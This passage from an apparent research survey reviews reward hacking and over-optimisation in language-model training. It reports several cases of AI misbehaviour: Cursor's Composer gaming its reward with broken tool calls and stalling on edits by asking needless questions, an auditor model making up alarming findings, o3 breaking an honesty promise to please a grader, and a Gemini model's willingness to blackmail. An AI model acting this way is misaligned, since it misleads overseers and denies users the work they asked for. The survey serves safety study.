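In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and three smaller models learned to predict its choices. Each smaller model then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward along each curve grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to $M$ explained 57.1%. These results are therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula $\sqrt{\log M}$.

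The test used neither human labels nor actual policy training. It supports the idea that limited comparisons cap how much optimisation is useful, but it can't confirm Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiment comes closer, because their model first improved under a weak judge and then got worse.

### Limiting the change or renewing the labels

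The simplest remedy is to stop early, or to use a KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted divergence grow with $\log(pM)$, so that a larger set of comparisons allows more optimisation. A limit that is too tight loses real improvement. In the itinerary example, stopping at three attempts avoids most impossible trips but loses more than 9 points of quality compared with stopping at ten.

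Gao and colleagues found that the penalty, though popular, had the same effect as early stopping. At a given distance from the original policy, an agent trained with the penalty had no higher true reward than one trained without it, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Distance is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a very small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour a lot.

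Fresh labels correct the reward model itself. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents exploited frozen reward models but did much better when people kept comparing new clips. The itinerary example suggests why this is efficient. A reviewer who checks 100 random itineraries will find about one impossible connection, while a reviewer who checks the top-scoring itinerary from each of 100 groups of 100 will find about 63. However, people have to keep labelling throughout training, and they have to notice the fault. If they don't check connections either, the new labels will contain the same mistake.

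### Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor renews its signal by training Composer on its customers' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a simulated computer is much easier to build than a simulated user. Real users remove that source of error. Cursor first used the method for Tab, its code-completion model, and then applied it to Composer:

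1. The current version of Composer works for customers, while software records how they respond.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and updates the model's weights.
3. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, to catch any serious decline.
4. If the results are good, customers get the new version and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues say older data would raise the risk of over-optimisation. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

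Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 with live users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The company does not report a margin of error or the number of users. These measures are also close to what the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent review would be.

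In the first hack, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so these attempts never earned a negative reward.

Discarding attempts with broken calls from the training data can make broken calls more common, even though they never earn a reward. Suppose a valid attempt at a hard task has a 20% chance of earning +1 and an 80% chance of earning −1. Its average reward is −0.6, so training makes valid calls less likely in that situation. Discarded attempts receive no penalty, so the probability lost by valid calls can shift to broken ones. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

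In the second hack, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it never wrote couldn't lower its score. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise further questions once the request was clear. Without intervention, the share of responses that contained edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline by monitoring that share and changed the reward to stabilise it, but didn't publish the new formula.

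Jackson and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Users complain when their code doesn't get written, which alerts developers to the hack. This is true only of failures that users notice. A hidden security flaw in code that stays in the project would count as a success until someone found it, and meanwhile the harm from the experiment falls on customers. Cursor also expects feedback to become rarer as agents take on tasks that last for hours, although users' feedback on a finished result should be a clearer signal.

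### An auditor that invented its findings

Independent checks help only if they are themselves hard to exploit. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to uncover unwanted behaviour in other models by questioning them. The first reward was based on how concerning the auditor's findings looked, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming results, often by pressing the other model for a confession.

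They then gave the other models a secret behaviour through hidden instructions and trained the auditor with a pass-or-fail reward. That didn't work either, as the auditor became aggressive and manipulative, or announced conclusions it hadn't established.

Comparing two investigations of the same model in the same scenario was more robust, probably because a judge can more easily spot an unsupported accusation next to a careful investigation. The researchers also had to include models with nothing to hide, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. In the best version, such models made up half of each training batch. That version's auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6.

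This remedy takes more work than a single score, because someone has to plant the hidden behaviours and supply the harmless cases, and every judgment needs two investigations. The auditor's scenarios still scored low on realism, at 14.0, though this was up from 4.6 and slightly above the larger model's 13.1.

### Approval without later rewards

Some reward hacks take several steps, and the early steps earn no reward by themselves. A coding agent might weaken a failing test and then submit broken code that passes it. Outcome training reinforces both actions because the final reward applies to the whole attempt.

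*MONA* (2025) breaks this link. Its name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each action gets credit for its immediate reward $r^I$ and for an overseer's approval $r^A$, but for nothing that happens later:

$$\text{credit for action } t = r^I_t + r^A_t.$$

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. The numbers below are invented.

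| Action | Immediate reward | Approval | Credit in outcome training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the test | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Submit broken code that passes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under MONA, the agent has no reason to set up the hack, but it still gets a reward of 1 for submitting broken code if the test was already weak. *MONA* accepts this limitation, arguing that single-step hacks are easier to deal with than multi-step ones.

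MONA is a form of reward shaping, but unlike Ng and colleagues' potential-based shaping, it is designed to change the best policy whenever that policy involves a plan the overseer wouldn't approve. This removes harmful plans, but also useful ones whose value the overseer can't see. The overseer must also judge the likely consequences of every action, which is a lot of work when an attempt has hundreds of commands, and an agent could still learn actions that merely look promising.

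### When the grader becomes the target

Fixing hacks one at a time may not be enough, because an agent might learn a more general habit of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the designers want, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that follows the designers' intentions, so success rates can't distinguish the two and training can't penalise reward-seeking.

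An agent's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it is acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked an o3 model for an odd number, but a block of data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model ignored the user's request. Models can also act on beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable test for this behaviour, because a capable model may recognise the test and choose the answer that looks best to an evaluator.

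Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They wrote fictional documents in which the grader favoured one behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, favoured the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on a matching set with the preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the two copies measures how much the model follows the grader.

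They did this with successive versions of o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor to be honest, then can complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards completion | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
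|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents. It changed its behaviour only after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended on the reward it expected. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often, perhaps because they drew attention to promises in general.

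The tendency to follow the grader on style, such as the choice of quotation marks, also rose during training on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend varied between tests. Behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve a grader. None of these versions had the safety training that a released model normally receives.

In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reward training, and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This was one person's course project, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every reward-trained model becomes a reward-seeker.

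Reward hacking seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. If so, a model that learns to exploit a loophole in a coding test may also misbehave on tasks unrelated to coding. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit or request the hack so that the model doesn't learn it as disobedience. Højmark and colleagues note that undesirable behaviour can still spread with this method.

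### Why a trait spreads

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits become more common during reward training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that act on a trait, and the researchers checked it on several training pipelines. They want to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that remedies can address the cause.

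A simplified case shows how such pressures work. Suppose an agent looks for the grading script in a share $q$ of its attempts, and those attempts earn $\Delta$ more reward on average than the others. If a single parameter controls this choice, a small policy-gradient step raises its log-odds in proportion to

$$q(1-q)\,\Delta.$$

With the same $\Delta$, the push is about 25 times as strong at $q = 0.5$ as at $q = 0.01$, so a rare trait can spread slowly for a long time and then spread much faster.

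More varied training may also make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* explores this hypothesis with a toy model. If 10,000 attempts all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced in every attempt. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, that trick can be reinforced in only 100 of them, while a strategy that works everywhere, such as reward-seeking, can still be reinforced in all 10,000. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare, and the variety needed follows roughly a power law in its starting probability.

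Doing what the user asked is also a general strategy, and it earns as much as reward-seeking when the grader rewards exactly what the user asked for. In that case, generality doesn't favour either strategy. Reward-seeking earns more when graders have flaws that an agent can predict. Adding environments with carelessly written verifiers could therefore encourage reward-seeking, even if each new environment improves the agent's success rate.

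### Faults that imitation passes on

Imitation can also teach unintended behaviour. If the people who recorded flight bookings always left the travel-insurance box ticked, the imitator will buy insurance that nobody requested. But unlike reward training, imitation has no built-in tendency to make a fault more common than it is in the recordings.

Removing bad examples from the training data often fails to remove the unwanted behaviour. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained only by supervised fine-tuning. Its unwanted traits included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. The paper traced both mainly to the teacher model whose responses Gemini had imitated. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples left the traits in place, but replacing the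 responses with another teacher's removed them.

The fault can therefore survive in data that look clean. The remedy is a different teacher, which requires a new set of responses and may have its own faults. Problems can also carry over between the two kinds of training. For example, a teacher that learned a bad habit from rewards can pass it on to a student trained without them.
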